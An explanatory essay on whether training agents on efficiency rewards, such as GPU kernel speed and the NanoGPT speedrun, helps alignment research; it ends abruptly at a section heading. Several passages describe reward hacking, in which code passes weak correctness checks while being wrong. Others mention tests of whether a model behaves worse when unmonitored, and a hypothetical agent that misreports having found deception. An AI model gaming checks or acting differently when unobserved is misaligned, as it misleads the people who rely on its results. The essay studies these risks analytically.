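# Does skill at making AI training faster carry over to alignment research?

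## What efficiency rewards teach and what alignment research requires

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of this work is experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Like the rest of AI development, these experiments need code, computer time and engineers. AI agents can now do part of the engineering. These agents are language models that write code, run it, look at the result and try again, sometimes for days.

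Developers can make agents better at engineering by rewarding them during training for speed gains that a computer can measure. It is less clear whether this training also makes agents more useful for alignment research, only some of which closely resembles the training tasks. That depends on which skills the rewards teach and how alignment researchers spend their time.

### Rewards that a program can compute

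In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is to write code, the model reasons about the problem in text and then writes a program. An automated test harness runs the program and turns the outcome into a single score, called the reward, so no human has to read the code. *CUDA-L1* (2025), a paper on RL for graphics-processor code, explains that common algorithms subtract a baseline from each score, or rescale it, before using it to weight the update. If four attempts at a task score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the baseline is their average of 1, the update makes the attempt that scored 2 more likely and the one that scored 0 less likely, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged.

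An efficiency reward is a reward of this kind for making a fixed computation faster or cheaper while its output stays correct. The most common target is the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most large AI models train. Two kernels can do the same arithmetic at very different speeds, depending on how they move data between slow and fast memory and how they divide the work among thousands of parallel threads. The simplest reward for a kernel is a ratio:

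$$R = \begin{cases} T_{\text{reference}}/T_{\text{new}} & \text{if the output is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the reference kernel takes 12 milliseconds and the agent's version takes 4, the reward is 3. A version that takes 2 milliseconds but gives a wrong output scores 0, although on speed alone it would have scored 6.

Published rewards are variations on this ratio. In *Kevin*, Baronio and colleagues (2025) add 0.3 for a correct kernel, so the example above would score 3.3. They also tried rewarding intermediate steps, such as code that merely compiles, but found that the model then produced kernels that compiled and were not necessarily correct. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai and colleagues (2026) replaced the raw ratio with one of four scores (−1, 1, 2 or 3) based on each kernel's correctness and speed, which worked significantly better in their tests. *Multi-turn RL with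 Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speed-up and caps it at a 16-fold gain, which scores 4, to keep a few extreme results from dominating training. A threefold gain would score about 1.6.

The agent learns whatever raises its reward. The word "correct" in the formula means only that the output passed a test, usually a comparison with the reference program on random inputs. According to *CUDA-L1*, earlier work used five such inputs, which proved too few for robust checking. A kernel that was right on those five inputs and wrong on others would get the full reward. A speed test with a weak correctness check therefore encourages reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's author did not intend.

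When the correctness check is sound, the training exercises engineering habits, because the agent has to find out where the time goes, rewrite that part, confirm that the results still match and measure again. Many systems let it do this over several rounds. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how *Kevin* spreads reward across rounds, so that an early attempt can earn credit for a later success. The agent in *CUDA Agent* repeats the cycle until its kernel is correct and runs at least 5% faster than the one produced by the automatic compiler in PyTorch, a neural-network library. In all of these systems, a person has already decided what to compute, what counts as correct and what counts as better.

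### The NanoGPT speedrun

A kernel is one operation among the many in a training run. A training speedrun applies the same idea to the whole run: contestants train a model to a fixed quality in the least elapsed time on fixed hardware. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules of the best-known example, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a language model until its loss on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, is 3.28 or lower. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At 3.28, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually come next is about 1 in 27.

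Contestants may not alter the stream of training or validation text, and they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Almost everything else is allowed, though the organisers have had to adjust the rules along the way. After the 21st record, they banned a compiler setting that cut about 3 seconds from the timed run but added about 25 minutes of untimed compilation beforehand.

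The first entry in the record table, dated 28 May 2024, is 45 minutes, the time a reproduction of OpenAI's small GPT-2 model took to reach the target. By March 2026, 36 contributors had submitted 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The latest claim, made on 28 October 2026 in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), is 6.7 seconds, against a previous record of 39.9 seconds. The method gives the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. If Brunborg's self-reported figure is correct, the time has fallen by a factor of about 400 in two and a half years, ignoring some small changes in how the organisers measure it.

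METR's note also sorts the 77 records by originality, which its author judged with help from an AI coding tool. Shallow and moderate changes, from upgrading a software library to adapting a published technique, accounted for roughly a 21-fold speed-up, out of 31-fold in total (the factors multiply). In a separate breakdown by where the ideas came from, imported ideas gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and ideas invented within the contest 1.6. Most of the gain therefore came from applying known ideas to a new target, although the table lists only successful attempts, so it doesn't show how many failed. The speedrun also produced real inventions, such as Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

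The contest converts easily into tasks for agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks built from successive records. In each task, the agent starts with one record's code, and its score is the fraction of the next record's time saving that it achieves. If one record is 45 minutes and the next is 31.4, an agent that reaches 38.2 minutes scores one half. A developer could use this score as a training reward.

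Speedruns require a kind of judgment as well as fast coding, because training runs are noisy and competitors have to decide whether a measured difference is real. The same code with a different random seed ends at a slightly different loss, and this variation can hide a small improvement. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports on 153 agent runs in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted noisy results. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one seed, or took a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against the idea. Stronger models tested borderline results again.

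### What alignment researchers do

Alignment researchers choose which experiments to run, build and run them, interpret the results, and reason about questions that experiments don't yet settle. One person often does all of this in the same week, but the activities differ a good deal in how quickly anyone can tell whether the work is good.

A typical building project comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. A single number in the list seldom has a single meaning: the same one may rise for legal text and for the names of rivers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a few active features out of a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. It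 turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $f$. A standard version of the training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The squared difference penalises errors in the rebuilt list, the sum penalises using many features at once, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A team that wants SAEs for every layer of a large model has to run that model over a lot of text, handle an enormous volume of activations and train dozens of networks. This is engineering, and an efficiency reward for it would be easy to write. The reward could fix the permitted error, the number of active features and the GPUs, then score the time taken.

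Choosing experiments is harder to score. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves worse when nothing suggests that anyone will check its work. The team could give the model the same requests with and without a sentence about monitoring. That would take an afternoon, but the model might react to the odd wording rather than the prospect of being checked. Training two copies of the model on documents that differ only in what they imply about monitoring would give a cleaner comparison, but it would take weeks. Which experiment is worth running depends on what the team already believes and what result would change its mind.

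Suppose researchers try to build a lie detector by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to separate the model's true statements from its false ones. The probe classifies 95% of new examples correctly. It may have learned something about falsehood, or it may just as well have learned that the false statements in the dataset contain more negations. The accuracy is the same either way, so interpreting the result requires someone to think of the rival explanation and find examples that distinguish the two.

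Some questions have no decisive experiment. For example, if an AI system more capable than its developers writes a long argument that its successor is safe to deploy, the developers need to decide what evidence to demand before they rely on it. Experiments with weaker systems are relevant, but part of the dispute is how far their results apply to stronger ones. Such work requires conceptual judgment, the ability to reason well about questions that no score or experiment can answer quickly.

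### Three kinds of transfer

Training on efficiency rewards could help alignment research in three ways, which people tend to run together.

Product transfer occurs when safety teams use the faster code or more efficient method that an optimizing agent produced. The agent doesn't need to have learned anything generally useful, because a kernel runs just as fast whether a trained agent, an untrained one or a human engineer wrote it.

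The claim of skill transfer is that the training makes the agent itself better at the engineering that safety projects need, including projects with no speed target. Debugging is a plausible case. According to METR, Station, an agent system credited alongside a human with one of the speedrun records, discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings. Human contributors had missed the bug for months. The same kind of bug in a safety experiment could invalidate its result. Establishing skill transfer would require comparing an agent's performance on engineering tasks outside the training, before and after it is trained.

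Judgment transfer would mean the training also makes the agent better at choosing questions, designing tests and interpreting results. Handling noise in speedruns gives some reason to expect a little of this transfer. But a speedrun always has an agreed measure of success, and the lie-detector project shows that a good measured result can leave the main question open.

An agent trained to make AI training faster can write code that helps alignment research, even if its judgment doesn't carry over. Suppose an agent trained on kernels speeds up a team's SAE training, cutting the machine time for 30 layers from 300 hours to 100, and the code is correct. The team then asks the same agent whether the model represents its own intention to deceive. The agent searches the SAEs for the feature that correlates best with deceptive passages, finds a strong correlation and reports that it has located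 deception. This conclusion is wrong, and the faster training let the agent reach it sooner. The agent never checked the feature on novels and news reports about liars, where it is just as active because it represents the topic of lying.

Experiments on large models depend on custom software and a great deal of computer time. People who favour training agents on efficiency rewards argue that better software and runs that use less computer time let safety teams test more ideas. Efficiency tasks are also among the few research-like tasks that can be scored easily and objectively, so agents can practise on them at scale. The tasks reward habits that make a good experimenter in any field, such as measuring before changing anything and distrusting a single run. On this view, engineering makes up so much of present alignment work that an agent with only the engineering skill would already be a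 large help.

Opponents argue that alignment research lacks judgment more than speed. An efficiency task gives the agent a goal, a test and a definition of success, and the hard part of alignment research is coming up with these. Training on such tasks may therefore produce agents that excel at improving a metric but are no better at judging whether it is the right one. Opponents also argue that faster training helps capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, at least as much as it helps safety. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a forum post about the contest, described the post as more or less original capabilities research.

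## How much faster engineering can speed up a safety project

An agent with only engineering skill could shorten a safety project a great deal if engineering takes up nearly all of it, but even a perfect engineer could at most double the pace if engineering takes up half. Safety researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth, and much of what they have published on the question consists of statements about whom they want to hire.

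### What safety organisations look for

In 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. He thought this was because the field had changed. Before language models like OpenAI's GPT-3, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. Now they could run experiments, which needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software. Jones was also recruiting, and told readers that anyone able to write a substantial change to a major machine learning library should apply. He may still have been right about the shortage, but he was writing before agents could write much of the code.

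Three years later, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Carson Jones and colleagues at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, reported on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts. It sorted researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; Connectors, who link theory to experiment and propose new directions; and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments. The backlog also included questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, so it was partly due to a shortage of experimental design.

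Few organisations wanted more Connectors because, according to yams and colleagues, most small organisations grow up around one founder's vision and hire people to carry it out. When asked whether another person with big ideas would help, one interviewee said "the ideas would have to be really good". Not every team put Iterators first. In a comment under the forum copy of the report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team pointed to the team's April 2024 update, which named managers as its most important hire because management capacity would probably limit the team's growth.

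By the end of 2025 the emphasis had moved towards judgment. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of that year, and they described a scarcity of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. MATS calls research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects well, perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Engineers are also missing from the list of hard-to-find people in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), which is based on a survey of 38 leaders. The list includes chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. The survey covered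 policy hiring as well as research, so it is weak evidence of what technical teams lack.

Anthropic now describes its own work very differently from how Jones did. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company says that writing code, running an experiment and producing a result take almost no human time, though they still use computing power. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude, its language model, writes it. It thinks people still have an advantage in choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. This describes AI development across the company, which sells Claude, and its safety teams may differ.

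None of this testimony measures how much of a project is engineering. Leaders were mostly saying whom they would hire next, which also depends on whom they already employ. An organisation can be desperate for engineers, or have enough of them, whether engineering is a third of its work or most of it. Predicting how much faster a project would go requires an estimate of how researchers divide their time.

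### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 50 working days, with 30 spent on engineering and 20 on choosing experiments and interpreting results. If an agent makes the engineering 10 times faster, that part takes 3 days. The other work still takes 20 days, so the project takes 23 days in total, which is about 2.2 times faster than before.

To put this in general terms, set the original length of the project to 1. Let $p$ be the share of the work that gets faster and $s$ the factor by which it does. The unchanged work takes $1-p$ and the faster work takes $p/s$, so

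$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

In the example $p$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 10, which gives $1/(0.4+0.06)$, or about 2.2. If the agent did the engineering instantly, $p/s$ would be zero and the speed-up would be $1/0.4=2.5$, which is the most that faster engineering can achieve. The formula is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in the 1960s to show how little extra processors help a program that must run partly in sequence.

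The table gives the overall speed-up for several values of $p$ and $s$.

| Share made faster ($p$) | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |

Making 90% of a project 3 times faster helps slightly more than making 60% of it 50 times faster. Efficiency rewards most directly train a large speedup $s$ on a narrow kind of task, but their value to a safety team depends more on whether the skill transfers to the rest of the engineering, such as debugging, data handling and building test environments.

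Anthropic's own tests illustrate how large gains in code speed can add much less to the speed of a whole project. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. If a team spent 60% of its project waiting for code like this to run, the older model's speed-up would make the project 1.7 times faster and the newer one's would make it 2.4 times faster. A 17-fold improvement in the test result would therefore make the project less than 1.5 times faster. The real gain may well be smaller, because a team's working code may have less room for improvement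 than the test's starting code.

Amdahl's law may also explain why the testimony changed. In the 50-day project, engineering falls from 60% of the time to 13% once the agent takes it over, while thinking and interpretation rise from 40% to 87%. A leader who had wanted more engineers would now want people with better judgment, even if the project needed no more judgment than before. The shift between Jones's appeal and the later interviews fits this pattern, although the interviewees were different people and the field had also grown.

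The formula works whether $p$ measures elapsed time, researcher hours or money, as long as the same measure is used throughout, but the three can give very different answers for the same project. In the earlier example, an agent cuts sparse autoencoder training from 300 machine hours to 100. This saves more than eight days for a team that can do nothing until the networks are ready, but a team that would have spent those days reading papers and planning saves only part of its computing bill.

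Solving the formula for its inputs gives a rough check on reported gains. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. If that estimate were right, AI must have sped up at least 75% of their work, no matter how much faster it made that part. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. In an earlier internal survey, its staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and a productivity gain of 50%. If $p$ is 60%, the assisted work went only about 2.25 times as fast. That figure already includes the time people spent correcting Claude, and it combines two self-reported numbers that respondents may not have thought of as related in this way.

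### The cost of supervision

Someone has to tell the agent what to build, read what it wrote, check the results and send back the parts that are wrong. If this takes a share $c$ of the project's original length, the formula becomes

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s+c}$$

Suppose an agent can do 90% of a project 20 times faster. Without supervision, the whole project would go 6.9 times faster. If supervision takes 5% of the original time, the speed-up drops to about 5.1. A 50-day project would then take 9.75 days: 5 days of work the agent can't do, 2.25 days of agent work, and 2.5 days of supervision, which is about a quarter of the total. Making the agent faster would have a limited effect, because even if its work were instant, the project would still take 7.5 days, a speed-up of 6.7.

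The size of $c$ depends on who supervises the agent. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. Skimping on review therefore makes $c$ look small at first, but either the work has to be done later in the project or an error remains in the published result.

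Training on efficiency rewards could raise or lower $c$. An agent that has learned to time its code and compare outputs with a reference may hand over work with fewer faults. But one that trained against weak correctness checks may have learned to write code that passes tests and is still wrong, which takes a reviewer the most time to deal with. A commenter on the post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (joshc, 2025) describes this problem with mathematics and unusual algorithms. Finding and fixing language models' mistakes there seems to take the commenter longer than doing the work from scratch, because the models are good at producing something that looks right. In the formula, this means $c$ is larger than the time saved, $p-p/s$, so the overall speed-up is below 1.

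### Greenblatt and Gillen on a 5- to 10-fold gain

In comments on the same post in February 2025, the safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Jeremy Gillen disagreed about how much limited agents could speed up their field. The post was about handing research over to AI systems and accepting their conclusions. Greenblatt pointed out that speeding up research demands much less of the systems than taking it over, which would require them to be fully competitive with people. He thought agents that could do machine learning tasks of about a week on their own, but had no really interesting ideas, could plausibly speed up safety work 5 to 10 times "if they were cheap and fast enough".

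Gillen accepted that this might hold for some kinds of safety work. But he thought real alignment involves a person gaining a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and he doubted that such tasks make up more than 90% of the path to that understanding. He chose 90% as the threshold because a researcher often has to know how an experiment was built to learn anything from it, and because agents make mistakes.

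Arithmetic can test the first half of this disagreement. If agents are instant and need no supervision, a 5-fold gain requires $p$ to be at least 0.8, and a 10-fold gain requires at least 0.9. Under those assumptions, Gillen's 90% is too strict for the lower end of Greenblatt's range. But Gillen was also counting time lost to communication and errors. If the agent works 20 times faster and supervision takes 5% of the original time, a 5-fold gain requires $p$ to be about 0.89, and a 10-fold gain requires $p$ to be 1, meaning the agent does the entire project. Gillen's 90% is then about right for the bottom of the range and too low for the top.

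The second half is about what should count as the work, which no formula can settle. Greenblatt meant the kind of experimental machine learning research that many safety teams already do. He argued that it can make serious misalignment less likely without any deep understanding, though it would still take some conceptual work, and that much of it will be easier once researchers have powerful AI systems to experiment on. For Gillen, $p$ is engineering's share of whatever finally solves the problem, and he called it a wild guess that this share was large. He said that if Greenblatt knew of a plan made up mostly of ordinary experiments, he should write it down and ask a funder to put a billion dollars into having every capable researcher start on it immediately.

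Greenblatt replied that the work isn't that easy to check or to scale up with money. Gillen thought this should worry anyone hoping to give the work to agents, since a funder who can't judge the work of hired researchers will have the same trouble with agents. He also wasn't sure that, once supervision was counted, using agents would be any better than people doing the work themselves. Greenblatt agreed that this was unclear and called his own view a best guess.

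Neither of them gave a measurement of $p$. It could plausibly reach 0.9 for an experimental project with a settled question, and Greenblatt's lower figure is reasonable for that kind of project. That figure is harder to defend when the question is still open. In an August 2026 trial reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues), agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

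### When cheap experiments replace deliberation

Amdahl's law assumes that the team does the same work as before, only faster. A team whose experiments took very little time and effort would probably work differently. This is the best objection to the low ceilings in the table. Anthropic similarly argues that ideas that transform AI development come years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this account, progress depends mostly on how many experiments people can run and how soon they get the results.

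The two tests described earlier, one quick and one careful, are meant to show whether a model behaves worse when nobody will check its work. If the careful test takes weeks, it makes sense to spend several days arguing about whether to run it. If an agent can set up both tests overnight, the team can run both and skip the argument. Some of that deliberation was needed only because engineering time was scarce.

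Replacing some of the thinking with extra experiments can speed up a project by more than the formula's maximum. Suppose extra experiments replace 8 of the 20 days of thinking in the 50-day project, and the agent cuts the engineering needed to set them up from 15 days to 1.5. The project now takes 12 days of thinking, 3 days for the original engineering and 1.5 for the new experiments, a total of 16.5 days. That is a speed-up of about 3, compared with the formula's maximum of 2.5 for a team that did as much thinking as before.

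But somebody has to understand the extra results. If that takes 6 days, the project is back to 22.5 days and the speed-up to 2.2, almost the same as without the extra experiments. The additional runs might still make the conclusion more reliable, which the formula doesn't measure. They help most when a result is easy to interpret and rules something out, and least when every result is open to the same rival explanation. For example, a team could train a hundred versions of the lie-detecting probe on the same dataset and get accuracies near 95% each time, but this wouldn't help them notice that the false statements contain more negations.

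Agents might eventually take over some of the thinking as well. In one Anthropic trial, they designed every experiment on a safety problem, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Handing over the thinking would raise $p$ directly, but the agents would need some judgment as well as speed. Even then, the team in the earlier example, which has to decide how far to trust a stronger successor, has no easy experiment to replace its reasoning. Computing power is another limit. An experiment that takes no researcher time can still occupy a great many GPUs, and testing whether sparse autoencoders are useful can take a lot of computing power. Faster code helps here because it lets a team run more experiments on the same machines.

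### Speeding up only narrow skills

Economists have studied a closely related problem, how AI affects the pace of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which better AI finds better training methods, which in turn produce better AI. It examines when this loop would make progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. The paper is mostly about capabilities research, but it also covers what happens when AI gets much better at some parts of research and not at others.

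In one of their models, training requires two processes and AI can improve only the second. They define the efficiency of each process, $A_1$ and $A_2$, as the inverse of the computing power it needs. Because the costs add up, overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}$$

If each process uses one unit of compute, the total is two. A 10-fold improvement in the second process cuts the total to 1.1, and a 100-fold improvement cuts it to 1.01. The 10-fold improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency, and going to 100-fold adds very little. This is Amdahl's law with $p$ equal to 0.5, applied to compute instead of working days. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while the easy part improves, then stalls unless AI also starts to speed up the bottleneck.

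Their second reason for expecting spurts, that some programs are already close to a natural ceiling, applies directly to kernels. If a kernel achieves half the maximum possible efficiency, no amount of training will let an agent make it more than twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to. For a safety team, this ceiling caps $s$ as well as the overall gain. With $p$ at 0.6 and $s$ at 2, the project goes about 1.4 times faster.

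A separate model distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so research on algorithms could accelerate without broad capabilities doing the same. Growth in broad capabilities depends on how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to them. That contribution could shrink over time if, for example, broad skills need data that is hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, and think it plausible that research agents will improve algorithms as measured by benchmarks while remaining weaker at vision, taste and major breakthroughs.

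They don't discuss whether alignment judgment would be among the skills that lag. Its results are slow and costly to check, which they associate with lagging, so applying their conclusion to it seems reasonable. They also allow for spillovers. For instance, a system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far less data, which would help with much more than the benchmark.

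The paper makes a rough calibration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. For progress to become self-sustaining, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%, by spreading the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Because the 4-fold figure is very likely too high, the true average for that period was probably below 9%. They also believe that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

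It is still uncertain how much the bottlenecks matter. In a note for METR, two of the nine economists write that data, computing power, experiments or the narrowness of AI's skills could each make an acceleration fade, but that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of these. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Safety teams could answer the same questions, and their answers would be better evidence of what limits a project than a list of hiring priorities.

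## Safety projects that gained from cheaper computation or automated tuning

Interpretability researchers have written more openly than most safety teams about how engineering and computing demands held them back. In 2024 they solved several of these problems by hand. By 2026 some were giving this work to AI agents and asking them to redesign the safety tools as well as speed up the code.

### Sparse autoencoders for commercial models

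In 2023 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find readable features in a single-layer language model, but it was unclear whether the method would work on much larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

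Much of the work was moving data. An SAE needs its training examples in random order, or it can learn patterns that come only from the ordering. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains that the team first divided the shuffling among many jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote out its own share. This took hours at first, then days as the data grew towards 100 terabytes. The replacement, adapted from a blog post on shuffling large datasets, works in passes. Each job reads only one slice of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. Together, the first files from all the jobs contain the first hundredth of the final order, so one huge shuffle becomes 100 smaller ones. With machines that hold 100 gigabytes in memory, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle 1,000. Anthropic gives no new timing, but says the team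 has stopped thinking about shuffling.

This work let the researchers look inside a model in commercial use, where they found features related to lying, power-seeking, flattery and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, because a model can represent lying without lying. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of the research, described the results as cherry-picked demonstrations and argued that SAEs had yet to prove competitive at diagnosing and fixing faults in models. The engineering made the experiment possible, but that isn't evidence that the experiment was the right one for safety.

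About 65% of the largest SAE's features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Only 7% of its features were dead, which left about 15 million in use. They changed the starting values of the SAE's parameters and added a term to the loss that gives dead features something to learn. The extra term increased the computation needed for training by about 10%. A reward for faster training steps would have penalised this change, even though it made far better use of the computing power.

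Gao and colleagues also wrote sparse kernels. Their SAE keeps only a fixed number of features active for each token, often a few dozen, and sets the rest to zero. Almost all the operations in ordinary matrix multiplication would involve those zeros, and the new kernels skip them. In theory, training then takes as little as a sixth of the compute. At the largest scale, the team had to spread one SAE over hundreds of GPUs, and a naive implementation could be 10 times slower than theirs.

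The findings about safety were modest. In an SAE trained on the much smaller GPT-2, the team quickly found features for profanity and child sexual content, and turning down the profanity feature made the model swear less. The GPT-4 SAE left out much of what the model uses. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's approximation, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

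### The cost of training one autoencoder

How much a sparse kernel saves depends on what else the project has to compute. This rough calculation doesn't come from Gao and colleagues. Suppose a language model produces 4,096 activations per token in the layer being studied, and the SAE has 131,072 features. The encoder, which turns activations into features, and the decoder, which turns features back into activations, then have about 537 million parameters each. Multiplying by either one takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 1.07 billion operations per token.

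A training step with ordinary kernels does this five times: once to compute the features, once to rebuild the activations, and three times to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

$$5\times 2\times 4{,}096\times 131{,}072\approx 5.4\text{ billion operations per token}$$

With sparse kernels, only the first multiplication is still full size, because the SAE must compute every feature to identify the largest. The other four involve only the active features and take almost no computation. This cuts the total by a factor of 5, to about 1.1 billion operations. The theoretical figure of 6 counts one more multiplication, but a simple reordering of the sums makes that one small even without sparse kernels.

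But the SAE needs activations from the language model, and running a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token. The whole job therefore goes from 21.4 billion operations per token to 17.1 billion, a gain of only 1.25 times. Amdahl's law applies again, because the SAE made up a quarter of the original work.

The result changes if the team stores the activations and reuses them. The table shows the computation needed to train ten SAEs on the same text, in billions of operations per token of that text.

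| | Ordinary kernels | Sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model again for each SAE | 214 | 171 |
| Run the model once and store the activations | 70 | 27 |

Storing the activations saves about a factor of 3 without any kernel work. Sparse kernels alone save a factor of 1.25, and the two together save a factor of 8. An agent rewarded only for kernel speed would have no reason to suggest storage, so somebody has to look at the whole project first. Storage also requires the team to hold and shuffle about 8 terabytes of data per billion tokens, at two bytes per number. Real gains would be smaller because the calculation ignores the time spent reading this data, and GPUs usually run sparse operations less efficiently than ordinary ones.

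### Cheaper labels and less to read

Features are of little use unless researchers know what they represent, so researchers show a language model passages in which a feature is active, ask it for a short label, and use a model again to score how well the label fits. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

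Much of the saving came from giving the scoring model an easier task. In the older method, the model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be at every token. EleutherAI asked the model only which passages contained the feature, or which ones had the right words marked. Scoring five passages took about 800 tokens of input and 12 of output, compared with 24,000 and 1,600 before. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer in both cases, the cost per million features fell from $96,000 to $2,540. Switching from Claude to Llama cut the cost of the whole job by another factor of 6 or 7, and neither change required faster code.

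An easier question can also be less informative. When EleutherAI had a model write new sentences to fit the labels, many of the sentences failed to activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in many settings, common automated scores did not distinguish SAEs trained on a real language model from SAEs trained on a network with random parameters. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score there can't mean that the labels describe something it learned. The price of a label fell about 150-fold, but it is much less certain how useful the labels are.

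Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a newer way to save researchers' time. An ordinary SAE lists active features separately for each token, so a 500-token reply with 50 active features per token gives researchers 25,000 entries to study. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the activations over the whole reply before training the SAE, which would leave 50 entries in this example.

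In one of Anthropic's test conversations, the model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features in the ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest in the averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. As judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a message. However, it picked the right message from ten only 74% of the time using averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary ones. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. If they hold up, averaged features would reduce the work of reading and interpretation, which faster kernels do not.

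### An agent that redesigned autoencoders

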